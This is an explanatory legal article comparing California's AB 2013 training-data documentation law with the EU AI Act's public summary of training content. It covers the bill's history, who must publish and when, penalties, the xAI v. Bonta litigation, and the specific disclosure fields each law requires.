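# Jacqui Irwin's AB 2013 compared with the EU AI Act's summary of training content

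## What are the two laws, and what was each meant to do?

AB 2013 and Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act both require AI companies to publish information about the data they use to train their models. AB 2013, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI, which produces text, images, video or audio resembling the data it learned from. The developer must post documentation about the training data on its own website, including a "high-level summary" of the datasets. The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 53(1)(d) applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into many products. The provider, as the Act calls the developer, must publish a summary of the training content (the EU Summary) using a form that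 the European Commission issued in July 2025 (the Template).

Training data is the material a model learns from, such as web pages, books, pictures, recordings and conversations with users. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model captures the patterns in that material, so errors and prejudices in the data can reappear in the output. Companies have several reasons for keeping the data secret. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the details of its dataset, citing competition and safety. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013* (2024), an analysis written for California's senators, repeats that explanation and also cites an article in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, according to which many companies do not document their data even internally, for fear of finding personal information and copyrighted works that they took without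 consent. Lawmakers have reason to protect trade secrets but not unlicensed copying, and outsiders can't easily tell which of the two a company is trying to hide.

### Irwin's bill

Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat who joined the State Assembly in 2014, wrote AB 2013. According to KQED's May 2024 profile, *The Legislature’s Top Expert on Tech is Taking on the Industry*, Irwin worked as an engineer on the Navy's Trident II missiles and co-chairs the Legislature's technology caucus, and the lobbying group TechNet named her its "Legislator of the Year" in 2017. TechNet still opposed AB 2013, as did nearly every other group that lobbies for the large technology companies.

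Irwin traced the idea for AB 2013 to a meeting of state legislators where a doctors' group discussed using AI to dispense medication. Nobody could tell whether such systems had built-in biases, because the companies did not have to disclose their training data. Irwin compared the problem to a drug trial that tested a medicine only on white suburban men.

Her formal statement of purpose was broader. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013* (2024), the first committee analysis of the bill, prints it in full. Irwin wrote that consumer confidence in AI had not kept pace with industry's adoption of it, and that confidence had to start with the selection of training data. Consumers could use the information to decide whether they trusted a product, compare it with competing products, and take their own measures against its weaknesses. The statement does not mention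 copyright, but others raised it. The Concept Art Association, which supported the bill, called the industry's way of acquiring data "unscrupulous, opaque and predatory", and the Senate Judiciary Committee listed copyright and privacy among the problems that disclosure would help clarify.

### How the bill lost detail

The bill was short when the California Legislature first printed it on 31 January 2024. It required "a description of each dataset", with five items of information about each, and a statement on whether the developer had used synthetic (computer-generated) data. In April Irwin expanded the list considerably, adding among other things the number of data points (the individual items in a dataset), their format, and sample values, which would have shown readers examples of the data itself.

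The Assembly privacy committee then proposed to replace "a description of each dataset" with "a high-level summary of the datasets". It reasoned that disclosing all the listed items for each dataset might let a competitor work out precisely what a company had trained on, even if no single item was a trade secret on its own. The change left the list itself largely as it was, so until August the bill would, oddly, have required developers to include sample values in a high-level summary.

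The Senate shortened the list. CalMatters' page *AB 2013* (2024) collects the bill's versions and official analyses, so readers can compare the April draft with the law the governor signed.

| | April 2024 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | All AI systems and services | Generative AI released since 1 January 2022 |
| Object of the description | Each dataset | The datasets, in a high-level summary |
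| Data points | Number, definition of each category, format, sample values | Number, which may be a general range, and a description of the types |
| Cleaning and processing | A description | Whether the developer did any, and for what purpose |
| Merged datasets | Full disclosure for each original dataset | No separate requirement |
| Dates of use in development | First and last | First |

The Senate made the largest change to the bill's scope on 19 August 2024, when it limited the bill to generative AI. Until then, the bill had also covered what the committees called predictive AI, which makes recommendations or scores people using data about them. Their example was Netflix suggesting a programme. The change excluded many of the systems that had led people to support the bill. Irwin got the idea for it from a case of AI calculating a dose of medicine, but a system that does this without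 generating text or images would ordinarily fall outside the final law. The California Labor Federation had supported the bill because of AI that decides whom to hire or evaluates employees, and such systems often only make predictions.

The amendment also seems to have reduced opposition to the bill. In June the Senate's list of opponents named eleven organisations, including associations of banks, insurers and land title companies, businesses with an obvious interest in predictive models. By 20 August there were three: TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the Software & Information Industry Association. Votes against the bill fell too. Plural's *AB 2013* (2024), a legislative tracking page, records that the Assembly passed the bill by 56 to 8 in May, the Senate passed it by 38 to 0 on 26 August, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes a day later by 75 to 0. Governor Gavin Newsom signed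 it on 28 September.

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat this history as a case study in how disclosure laws become vague. Each concession to industry answered a specific complaint, but in their view the resulting law neither guarantees enough disclosure to meet the bill's original goal nor provides for enforcement. Irwin's own example supports the first point. They argue that an auditor needs the whole dataset, or a large random sample of it, to check whether it represents the population, and a summary supplies neither. Sample values would not have been enough either, so the April draft had not solved this problem before it was amended.

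### The objections and the replies

The California Chamber of Commerce wrote to the Assembly committee on behalf of an industry coalition. Its main worry was trade secrets, because choosing data takes expertise and the choice helps distinguish one developer from another. The committee responded with the "high-level summary", but xAI, the developer of the Grok models, later made the same complaint in a lawsuit against the law.

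The coalition also asked for four changes, and the committee answered them one by one:

- **A clearer definition of "training", and a limit to high-risk AI.** The committee agreed that testing and validating a model are not fundamental to training, and suggested that Irwin might define the term differently. On the limit to high-risk AI it gave no reply. The final law still counts testing and validation as training, and has no risk threshold.
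- **A narrower definition of "developer".** The committee called the definition "broad, but not vague": whoever produces or substantially modifies a system through training must describe the data used.
- **An exemption for products already on the market.** Since the bill was meant to protect consumers, the committee saw no reason to exempt products they were already using. It did concede that developers might have no record of when they had first and last used a dataset, and suggested a narrow exception. A June draft let developers of older systems rely on information "reasonably available" to them; the final law drops that clause and excludes systems released before 2022.
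- **An express ban on private lawsuits.** The committee thought this unnecessary. The bill contained no enforcement mechanism, so enforcement would probably rest on the Unfair Competition Law, a general California statute.

The coalition also doubted that disclosure would help consumers at all, because knowing what a model was trained on does not reveal how well it will perform a particular task. This objection directly challenges Irwin's stated purpose, and it went unanswered. Shen and colleagues, who have no stake in secrecy, support it. They point out that a developer can correct for skewed data during training, for instance by giving more weight to under-represented groups, so a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. Training data is still evidence about a product, but it is weaker evidence than Irwin's comparison with drug trials implies, since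 a drug trial measures the effect of the finished medicine.

Chamber of Progress, another industry group, opposed the bill outright. It argued that disclosure would reduce competition by exposing business strategies, and that the phrase "but not be limited to" before the list of required items left companies unsure what the state expected. The committee did not reply to the complaint about wording, and the phrase is in the final law.

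Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that supported the bill, warned that the difficulty would lie in "defining the formats for the disclosures". Engineers could use highly technical documents, it said, but a bill meant for the public would have to prescribe a format, or companies might publish texts that only a trained engineer could follow. The Legislature never added one, so a developer may choose the length, layout and technical level of its California documentation. Nothing in the law makes different companies' documents easy to compare, although comparison was one of the three uses that Irwin had named.

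### Did California draw on the EU law?

The EU adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024, while AB 2013 was before the Senate, so California's legislators could have borrowed from it. CalMatters reproduces six official analyses of the bill, from the committees and floors of both houses, and none mentions EU law. Irwin doesn't mention it in her statement in those analyses or in her remarks in the KQED profile. As precedents from elsewhere, the Senate analyses cite a bill in the US Congress and an open letter from media organisations. The Template could not have been a model, because the Commission published it ten months after Newsom signed AB 2013.

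The two laws nevertheless define artificial intelligence in almost the same words. California's law describes a machine-based system that varies in its autonomy and that can, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infer from its input how to generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. Article 3(1) of the AI Act has the same elements, adds that a system may adapt after deployment, and gives examples of outputs. Both definitions probably derive from that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), though the Assembly privacy committee said only that it had taken the wording from other AI bills before it. In June the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted industry groups asking California to follow the OECD on autonomy, although the Assembly had already added such language to the bill in May. The resemblance has limited practical effect, because California's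 duty applies only to generative AI systems and the EU's only to general-purpose models.

### The European duty

Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", following a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Most of the guidance on what "sufficiently detailed" means is in Recital 107, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles of an EU law and help courts and regulators interpret them. Under the recital, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" in scope but not "technically detailed". It might list the main data collections used to train the model and describe the other sources in a narrative, while taking trade secrets into account.

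The AI Office turned this into a form through consultation. It received over 430 responses between 30 July and 18 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Office then presented a preliminary approach to the people helping to draft its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and the final version takes account of comments from 111 stakeholders, including AI providers, rightsholders' organisations, academics and public authorities. The Commission describes the result as a "common minimal baseline", in which every provider fills in the same fields and may add more.

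The first aim in the Explanatory Notice is to help people enforce their rights. Rightsholders, meaning the owners of copyright and related rights, can hardly object to the use of their work if they cannot find out about it. The notice goes on to name other beneficiaries:

- individuals, who may exercise their rights over personal data, and consumers
- companies that build products on a model and need to judge how diverse its data is, so as to avoid discrimination and respect linguistic and cultural diversity
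- researchers who study a model's limitations and risks
- competitors and business customers, who may learn, for example, whether a provider trained one model on the outputs of another

Irwin wrote AB 2013 for consumers. The EU's notice mentions them only at the end of its paragraph on data protection, in one sentence saying that their interests "may also be relevant". The EU Summary is mainly for people with a legal claim, whereas AB 2013 was meant for people choosing a product.

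That difference also shaped the treatment of trade secrets. California made the whole disclosure more general, while the European Commission varied the detail by source and required specifics only where people need them to exercise their rights. Providers can say little about licensed data, because the rightsholders signed the licences and already know about the use. They have to say more about public datasets, whose contents are already public, and about material they copied from websites, whose owners may have no other way to learn that it was used. They do not have to disclose the exact mix of sources.

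Even so, the Template does not require providers to list individual works. The Commission reasoned that such a list would go beyond the "summary" that Article 53(1)(d) requires. An author can therefore learn from an EU Summary that a provider used a certain collection of books without learning whether it included their own. Neither law requires the kind of disclosure that Shen and colleagues argue is needed to protect copyright, in which a creator submits a work and the developer says whether the training data contained it.

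## Who must publish, when, and what happens if they do not?

AB 2013 applies to products, while Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act applies to the models inside them. In California, anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" a generative AI system or service for use by the public must publish documentation. The law counts state and local agencies as developers, makes no exception for small companies, and covers free products as well as paid ones. It excludes a company's affiliates and a hospital's medical staff from "members of the public", so a hospital that builds a tool only for its own doctors does not have to publish documentation.

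Providers that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must publish an EU Summary. The European Commission confirms that this includes providers of free and open-source models, although the AI Act exempts them from some other paperwork.

The Legislature exempted three kinds of system from AB 2013:

- systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, for example by detecting intrusions or fraud
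- systems whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in US national airspace
- systems developed for national security, military or defence purposes and available only to a federal entity

These exemptions are narrow. A chatbot that the armed forces use still needs documentation if the public can use it too. The AI Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. AB 2013's other two exemptions would be largely unnecessary in the Act, since a model that can only fly aircraft or detect intrusions is not general-purpose and so needs no summary.

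### An image generator, a chatbot and a fine-tuned model

A start-up whose app only draws tattoo designs would have to publish documentation in California, because the app generates images and the public can use it. The EU probably would not require it to publish a summary, because that duty applies to providers of general-purpose models. By the rough test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines for providers, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn a text prompt into images or video. A small model trained on tattoos would fall below that threshold and be too specialised, but a large image generator that draws whatever the user describes could well qualify.

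A chatbot built on one of the most capable AI models falls under both laws. If a company sells the same model as a chatbot and as a coding assistant, it publishes one summary for the model in the EU. The Commission lets it reuse that text for other models or versions if the content would be identical. California requires documentation for each system or service, so both products need it, though the company can put it all on one page.

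The laws differ most in how they treat a company that fine-tunes another firm's model (trains it further on a smaller set of data). In California, fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes how a system works or performs, and anyone who does this for public use becomes a developer. Therefore, Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026), in *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, urge companies to check whether they count as developers and to audit where their training data came from.

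The EU's threshold for companies that modify a model is much higher. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that is more than 10²⁵ operations of further training. Fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the original computation, so most companies that fine-tune will have a duty to publish in California but not in the EU. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is one of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk".

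If a modifier crosses the European threshold, its EU Summary covers only the data used for the modification and names the original model. California's rule is less clear. The law requires documentation of data "used by the developer to train" the system, which suggests that a fine-tuner needs to describe only its own data. But the high-level summary must cover the datasets "used in the development" of the system, which could include all the data used to build the original model, and the fine-tuner may have no way of knowing what that was.

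### When publication is due

| | California documentation | EU Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025 |
| Older releases | Those since 1 January 2022, by 1 January 2026 | Models on the market before 2 August 2025, by 2 August 2027 |
| New releases | Before the public can use them | By the date the model enters the EU market |
| Updates | Before each substantial modification | At six-month intervals when further training calls for an update, or sooner if the change is material |
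| Missing records | No allowance | For older models, providers may leave gaps if they state and justify them |
| Place | The developer's website | The provider's website and wherever it publicly distributes the model |

The Grok models show how the deadlines differ for older releases. According to *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI released Grok-1 in November 2023 and three more generations after it, ending with Grok-4 in July 2025. California required documentation for all four by 1 January 2026. If xAI placed them on the EU market at about the same time as elsewhere, it has until August 2027 to publish their EU Summaries. If Grok-4 had come out a month later, xAI would have had to publish its summary on the day of release.

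California's law ties updates to changes in the product, while the EU's ties them to changes in the training data. In California, retraining that noticeably improves a chatbot requires documentation even if the developer used the same kinds of data as before. In the EU, a provider that trains its model on a major new dataset may have to revise its EU Summary even if users notice no difference.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed several deadlines, but apparently none for the EU Summary. *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the delays concern high-risk AI systems, and lists training-content summaries among the duties that the AI Office would enforce from 2 August. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the amendment also gave the Commission exclusive supervision of AI systems that companies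 build on their own general-purpose models, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. These powers concern finished systems, so companies like Google and Meta face more supervision, but the summaries they must publish for their models stay the same.

### Penalties

California would have to enforce AB 2013 through its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits business practices that break almost any other law. The Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can ask a court to order compliance and impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. The total would be trivial for a large developer if a missing document counts as one violation, but it could be enormous if each Californian who used the product counts as a separate one. No court has yet decided how to count violations of AB 2013.

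Private parties can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the violation, a condition voters added in 2004. They can obtain an injunction or restitution, but not damages or the civil penalty. A subscriber might argue that they would not have paid for a chatbot if they had known what was in its training data. An illustrator whose drawings a company copied would have a harder time, because the copying would have caused the same loss even if the company had published the required documentation.

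The EU's penalties are larger and more certain. The AI Office can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned, and also allow the Commission to evaluate models and restrict access to them. Anyone may complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach within its remit, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. A European rightsholder who finds an EU Summary inadequate can therefore complain without proving a financial loss.

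The AI Office may respond to such a complaint by checking whether the provider has filled in the Template correctly, and may demand corrections. It won't check whether a particular work was in the training data, and it leaves whether the provider collected the data lawfully to copyright and data protection law.

The AI Office has begun to use its powers, sending its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, had found the Office "very cooperative" until then. He takes the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready. No fine over an EU Summary has become public.

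LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, noted in a commentary on the xAI lawsuit that California's Attorney General had neither issued guidance on AB 2013 nor started any enforcement. The state Justice Department has been interested in enforcing the law since at least 2025. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) links to the department's request for money to monitor and enforce it. So far, the only court case about AB 2013 to attract much attention is one that a developer brought against the state.

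### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline. The next day it posted a short disclosure that, by its own account, revealed no trade secrets. In January it asked the federal court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law while the case went on. To get one, xAI had to show among other things that it was likely to win. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026.

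California first tried to have the case stopped by arguing that xAI lacked standing, meaning a sufficient stake to sue. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that this failed because Bernal found the threat of enforcement credible. xAI had complied only in part and plainly wanted to disclose no more, and the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it.

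The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. xAI claims that its datasets' sources and sizes, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets and therefore its property. A trade secret loses its value once competitors know it, so xAI argues that forced publication takes this property, and California offers no compensation. The company's motion uses legal data as an example. Many developers might collect rulings from the courts' own websites, while some might use less obvious sources such as Justia, a legal information site. A rival that learned of the additional source could collect the same data.

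Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's case too general. The company had conceded that AI developers' datasets overlap, and had not alleged that its own were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. The Justia example is also too general, because it describes what some developers might do and includes nothing specific to xAI. Courts can receive trade secrets under seal, so xAI may be able to supply the missing details without making them public.

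xAI also argues that California is violating the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. US courts usually apply "strict scrutiny" to laws that dictate what someone must say, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. Few laws survive this test. Commercial speech gets less protection. Under the Supreme Court's 1980 *Central Hudson* test, a law regulating it must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

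California says the documentation is ordinary product information. In its appeal brief, quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), the state calls it "classic commercial speech" because it helps consumers decide which model to use. xAI replies, much as the industry coalition did in 2024, that consumers care how well a model performs. xAI already publishes test results, including tests for political bias, and it thinks only competitors have the expertise to exploit details about datasets.

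Bernal agreed with California on the type of speech and applied the *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his opinion at length. Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. Someone might want to know, for instance, whether a developer had trained a model on certain medical data. xAI had also accused the state of trying to influence its models' viewpoints, quoting a phrase about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal pointed out that the phrase came from the California Labor Federation and that nothing in the law regulates what models produce.

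The ruling was nonetheless close on this claim. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because evidence might show that high-level summaries do little for consumers or that the law demands more than it needs to. Shen and colleagues' doubts that a summary can reveal bias could help xAI here. The more California stresses that the summaries are too general to expose trade secrets, the harder it becomes to show that they tell consumers much. xAI has the opposite problem, since it has to argue that rivals would gain a great deal from the same text that it says is useless to customers.

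A law can violate due process if it is too vague for people to tell what it requires. xAI complains that AB 2013 does not define "dataset", does not say how general a "high-level summary" may be, and introduces its list of topics with "including, but not limited to". It argues that cautious developers would have to disclose too much and that officials could enforce the law arbitrarily. Bernal found the list precise enough to make up for the open-ended phrase before it, and noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

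Two questions that matter to companies using other firms' models remain unanswered. Judge Bernal said that distinguishing "training" data from "development" data would require more evidence of the Legislature's intent and the industry's usage. The judge also declined to decide whether developers must document systems they license from others, because xAI had not claimed to license any.

### The appeal

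xAI took the refusal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Its opening brief, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), seizes on a concession in Bernal's order. The judge had acknowledged that "consumer curiosity" alone is generally not a sufficient reason to compel speech. xAI says California offered no other reason, and that Bernal should not have refused the injunction on the chance that the state might find one later. Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, took California's side. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its brief, which argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that bring accurate information about commercial products to the public.

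The court heard the case on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. That question concerns the weakest part of the law, its open-ended list. As of 28 November the court had not published a decision. The proceedings before Bernal are on hold in the meantime, but developers still have to comply with AB 2013.

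Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* argues that if the judges apply strict scrutiny and strike down AB 2013, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, whether or not it concerns AI. A ruling against AB 2013 on trade secret or vagueness grounds would probably do less damage to other transparency laws.

The judges could also block some of AB 2013's requirements and let others stand, as the Ninth Circuit recently did with California's climate disclosure laws. King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California’s SB 253 and SB 261* (2026) explains that the parties in that case also disagreed over whether the state was compelling speech or merely requiring factual commercial information. The court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked mandatory reports on indirect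 emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. AB 2013's twelve topics also vary in how factual they are. The dates on which a developer collected its data are plain facts, but explaining how each dataset serves the product's purpose involves some judgement, so xAI may find that requirement easier to attack.

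## Which law asks for more detail about the data?

The EU asks for more detail about where training data came from, including the names of some datasets and websites. California's questions are more general, but they cover matters that the European Commission's Template omits, such as whether the data includes personal information and when the developer first used it. The twelve topics in AB 2013 compare with the Template's fields as follows.

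| | California documentation | EU Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets, a list of scraped domains, and much less for licensed data |
| 2. Purpose | How the datasets further the system's intended purpose | No field |
| 3. Size | Number of data points, which may be a general range | One of three size bands for each modality |
| 4. Types of data | Types of labels, or general characteristics if there are no labels | Types of content in each modality, and languages |
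| 5. Intellectual property | Whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of the data, or all of it is in the public domain | No overall question |
| 6. Purchase or licence | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Whether the provider has licences from rightsholders, and whether it obtained other private datasets |
| 7. Personal information | Whether the datasets include any | No overall question |
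| 8. Aggregate consumer information | Whether the datasets include any | No field |
| 9. Processing | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why | Steps to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content |
| 10. Collection period | The period, and whether collection continues | First and last month for scraped data; latest month for the data as a whole |
| 11. First use | Dates of first use in development | No field |
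| 12. Synthetic data | Whether the developer used it | Its modality and the models that generated it |
| Crawlers | No topic | Names, purposes and behaviour |
| User data | No topic | Whether the provider used any, and from which products |

### Size and content

AB 2013 lets developers give the number of data points in "general ranges" but does not set the ranges. The Template sets separate ranges for each modality. It measures text in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes.

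| Modality | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

The EU's size bands are so wide that a provider with 2 billion tokens of text ticks the same box as one with 9 trillion. A range given under California's law could easily be more informative. The advantage of the bands is that all providers use the same ones and measure their data at the same stage, after cleaning and before training. The EU lets providers leave out datasets that keep changing, whereas California expects an estimate for those.

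Under the Template, providers give a general description of the content in each modality (fiction, news or source code, for example) and of the languages, particularly the EU's official ones. They should add regional or demographic characteristics if that information is readily available. In California, the description depends on whether the data has labels. A developer would describe the types of labels on animal photographs labelled by species, but the general characteristics of unlabelled photographs.

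### Where the data came from

California requires developers to disclose "the sources or owners of the datasets", whatever kind of data they contain. The EU's Template has separate fields for public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, scraped data, user data, synthetic data and anything else, such as books the provider scanned itself.

The Template defines a public dataset as one that a third party compiled and that anyone can download for free. The provider must name and link to each large one, meaning any that is more than 3% of all the public data it used in that modality. It can't avoid this by splitting a dataset into smaller pieces. If it used only part of a dataset, it explains how it chose that part. Smaller datasets need only a general description.

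Because the threshold is relative, whether a dataset counts as large depends on how much public data the provider used. A collection of books with 100 billion tokens exceeds the threshold if the provider used 2 trillion tokens of public text, since 3% of that is 60 billion. If the provider used 5 trillion tokens, the threshold rises to 150 billion and the provider does not have to name the collection. Authors are therefore less likely to find the collection named in the summaries of the companies that train on the most public data.

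The Template requires the most detail about data that the provider scraped from websites, or had someone else scrape for it. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) drew up 242 checks for judging an EU Summary, of which 46 concern scraped data and 14 concern user data. The provider must name its crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), state their purposes and describe how they behave, such as whether they respect paywalls and robots.txt, the file that lists the pages a site's owner wants crawlers to avoid. It must also give the months in which it collected the data and describe the kinds of website it came from.

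Then it lists the domains, such as example.com, that supplied the most content. Larger companies list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Because the ranking is by size, an illustrator's personal website will rarely make the list. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that companies tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped an unlisted domain.

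The domain list also has a large gap, because it excludes public datasets that others compiled, including the web snapshots published by the non-profit Common Crawl. A provider that runs its own crawler has to list thousands of websites, but one that downloads much the same pages from Common Crawl names the snapshot instead.

For user data, the provider states whether it trained on people's conversations with the model or on data from its other products, such as an email service or a social network, and describes those products. It does not have to publish the personal information itself. The European Commission's *General FAQ* refers people who want to know more to the provider's privacy statement. This field does not cover data that business customers supply to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose.

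California requires more detail than the EU about licensed data. A provider that licensed a newspaper's archive needs to state in its EU Summary only that it has such licences and that they cover text. AB 2013 has no exception for licensed datasets, so the developer must give their sources or owners, describe their purpose and give the dates of collection and first use. The difference is greatest for companies that rely on licences, such as Bria AI, which trained its Bria 3.2 model only on licensed data. Blankvoort and colleagues note that the Template requires relatively little disclosure about such data.

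### Synthetic data and processing

In California, a developer need only say whether it used synthetic data, and may add why it needed the data. In the EU, a provider must name any general-purpose model on the market whose output it trained on. If it used a model that is not on the market, including one of its own, it gives information about that model and, where rightsholders or others need it, a general description of that model's training data. Without this rule, a provider could train a private model on books, use that model's output to train a public one, and report only the output.

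The two definitions of synthetic data also differ. California's covers artificial data that has some of the statistical characteristics of the "seed data" from which it was made. This could include records generated by a simple statistical program, which the Template would not count as AI output. The Template clearly covers a chatbot's answers to new questions, but California's definition might not, because there may be no seed data that the answers imitate.

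Both laws require developers to disclose something about how they processed their training data. In California, a developer must say whether it cleaned or modified the data and for what purpose, so one that removed duplicate pages to improve its model should mention it. The EU summary has only an optional field for this, and its compulsory fields on processing cover copyright opt-outs and illegal content. EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining, which is automated analysis, unless the rightsholder has opted out. The provider must describe how it, or whoever compiled its datasets, respected those opt-outs. It must also describe in general terms how it kept out or removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, for example with keyword lists or classifiers.

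### What only California asks for

AB 2013 explicitly requires developers to disclose whether any of the data is protected by intellectual property rights. For a model trained on large amounts of web text, the answer will almost always be yes, because copyright arises as soon as someone creates a work. Shen and colleagues consider such a disclosure too vague to help creators. The disclosure is more informative for a specialised model, whose developer might truthfully report that it used only books in the public domain.

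The questions about personal and aggregate consumer information use definitions from California's privacy law. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), personal information is anything that could reasonably be linked to a particular consumer or household. Aggregate consumer information describes a group and can't be linked back to anyone in it. Average grocery spending by district would qualify, but individual shopping records with the names removed would not. The privacy law also excludes much lawfully public information from its definition of personal information, so a developer might argue that names on ordinary web pages do not count. In the Template, personal data comes up in the descriptions of some datasets, and the fields on user data often imply it, but the Template has no question about personal data in the training data as a whole.

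The EU summary has no field for the date of first use. That date could matter in a dispute if it showed that a developer was using an archive before it signed a licence for it. The EU also doesn't ask how the datasets further the product's purpose. California does, and a developer could give a useful answer, such as that it added medical journals so that its chatbot could answer health questions. But xAI asks in its court motion whether it must reveal how it values individual datasets or can "simply state" that the data makes its models more effective. If the general statement is enough, consumers will learn almost nothing from these answers.

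California counts testing and validation as training, so developers must also document the data used for them. The Commission's Explanatory Notice covers every stage from the first training run to fine-tuning and alignment (training a model to behave as its developer intends), but does not mention test data. Test data matters because a model's score means little if the questions were in its training data. A high-level summary might identify the tests, but it would hardly prove that none of their questions were in the training data. The EU's compulsory fields also exclude documents that a chatbot looks up while answering a question, unless the model learns from them.

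### What AB 2013 leaves unclear

AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point". In a collection of 10,000 novels, a data point could be a novel, a page or a token, so the count could be anywhere from 10,000 to more than a billion. Developers can choose the unit that suits them, and readers cannot interpret the count unless the developer names the unit.

It is also unclear whether AB 2013 requires developers to name their datasets. "Sources" could mean a list of named collections or a phrase such as "publicly available information on the internet". xAI raises the same doubt in its motion and says it can't tell whether a summary should be 100 words or 100 pages. Goodwin, a law firm, reads "data" and "datasets" broadly, as any item a developer used in training, including creative works. It reasons that AB 2013 refers to data protected by copyright, and that US copyright protects creative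 expression rather than data points. Even on that reading, a developer has to decide how finely to divide its data when describing it.

The wording of AB 2013's twelve topics makes it harder to tell how much detail the law requires. The topics refer to "the datasets" in the plural, so a developer might describe the purpose of all its data in one sentence or write a separate sentence for each dataset. The Legislature replaced a description of "each dataset" with "a high-level summary", which suggests that one description of all the data is enough, at least for most topics.

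The Template avoids much of this uncertainty by defining a dataset as "a single, pre-packaged collection of data", which remains one dataset after the provider has filtered it. But many of its fields call for a narrative, and Blankvoort and colleagues found that providers completed them in such different forms that consistent assessment was difficult. They would prefer a more structured form. California has no form at all. Shen and colleagues point to the state's experience with privacy disclosures, which also had no standard format and which critics called "functionally useless".

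### Trade secrets

The Commission designed the summary's fields to protect trade secrets. Providers give the size of their data for each modality but not for each source, so a competitor can't calculate how much of a model's text came from licensed newspapers and how much from web forums.

The Commission asks for little about licensed data because the rightsholders already know about the use. But it also asks for little about private datasets that a provider obtains from data brokers or other third parties without a licence from the rightsholders. The provider must name the main ones only if they are publicly known. Otherwise, a general description of their modality, content and language is enough. An author whose book is in such a dataset has not agreed to its use and may never learn of it, which makes this the weakest part of the Template for the people it is mainly supposed to help.

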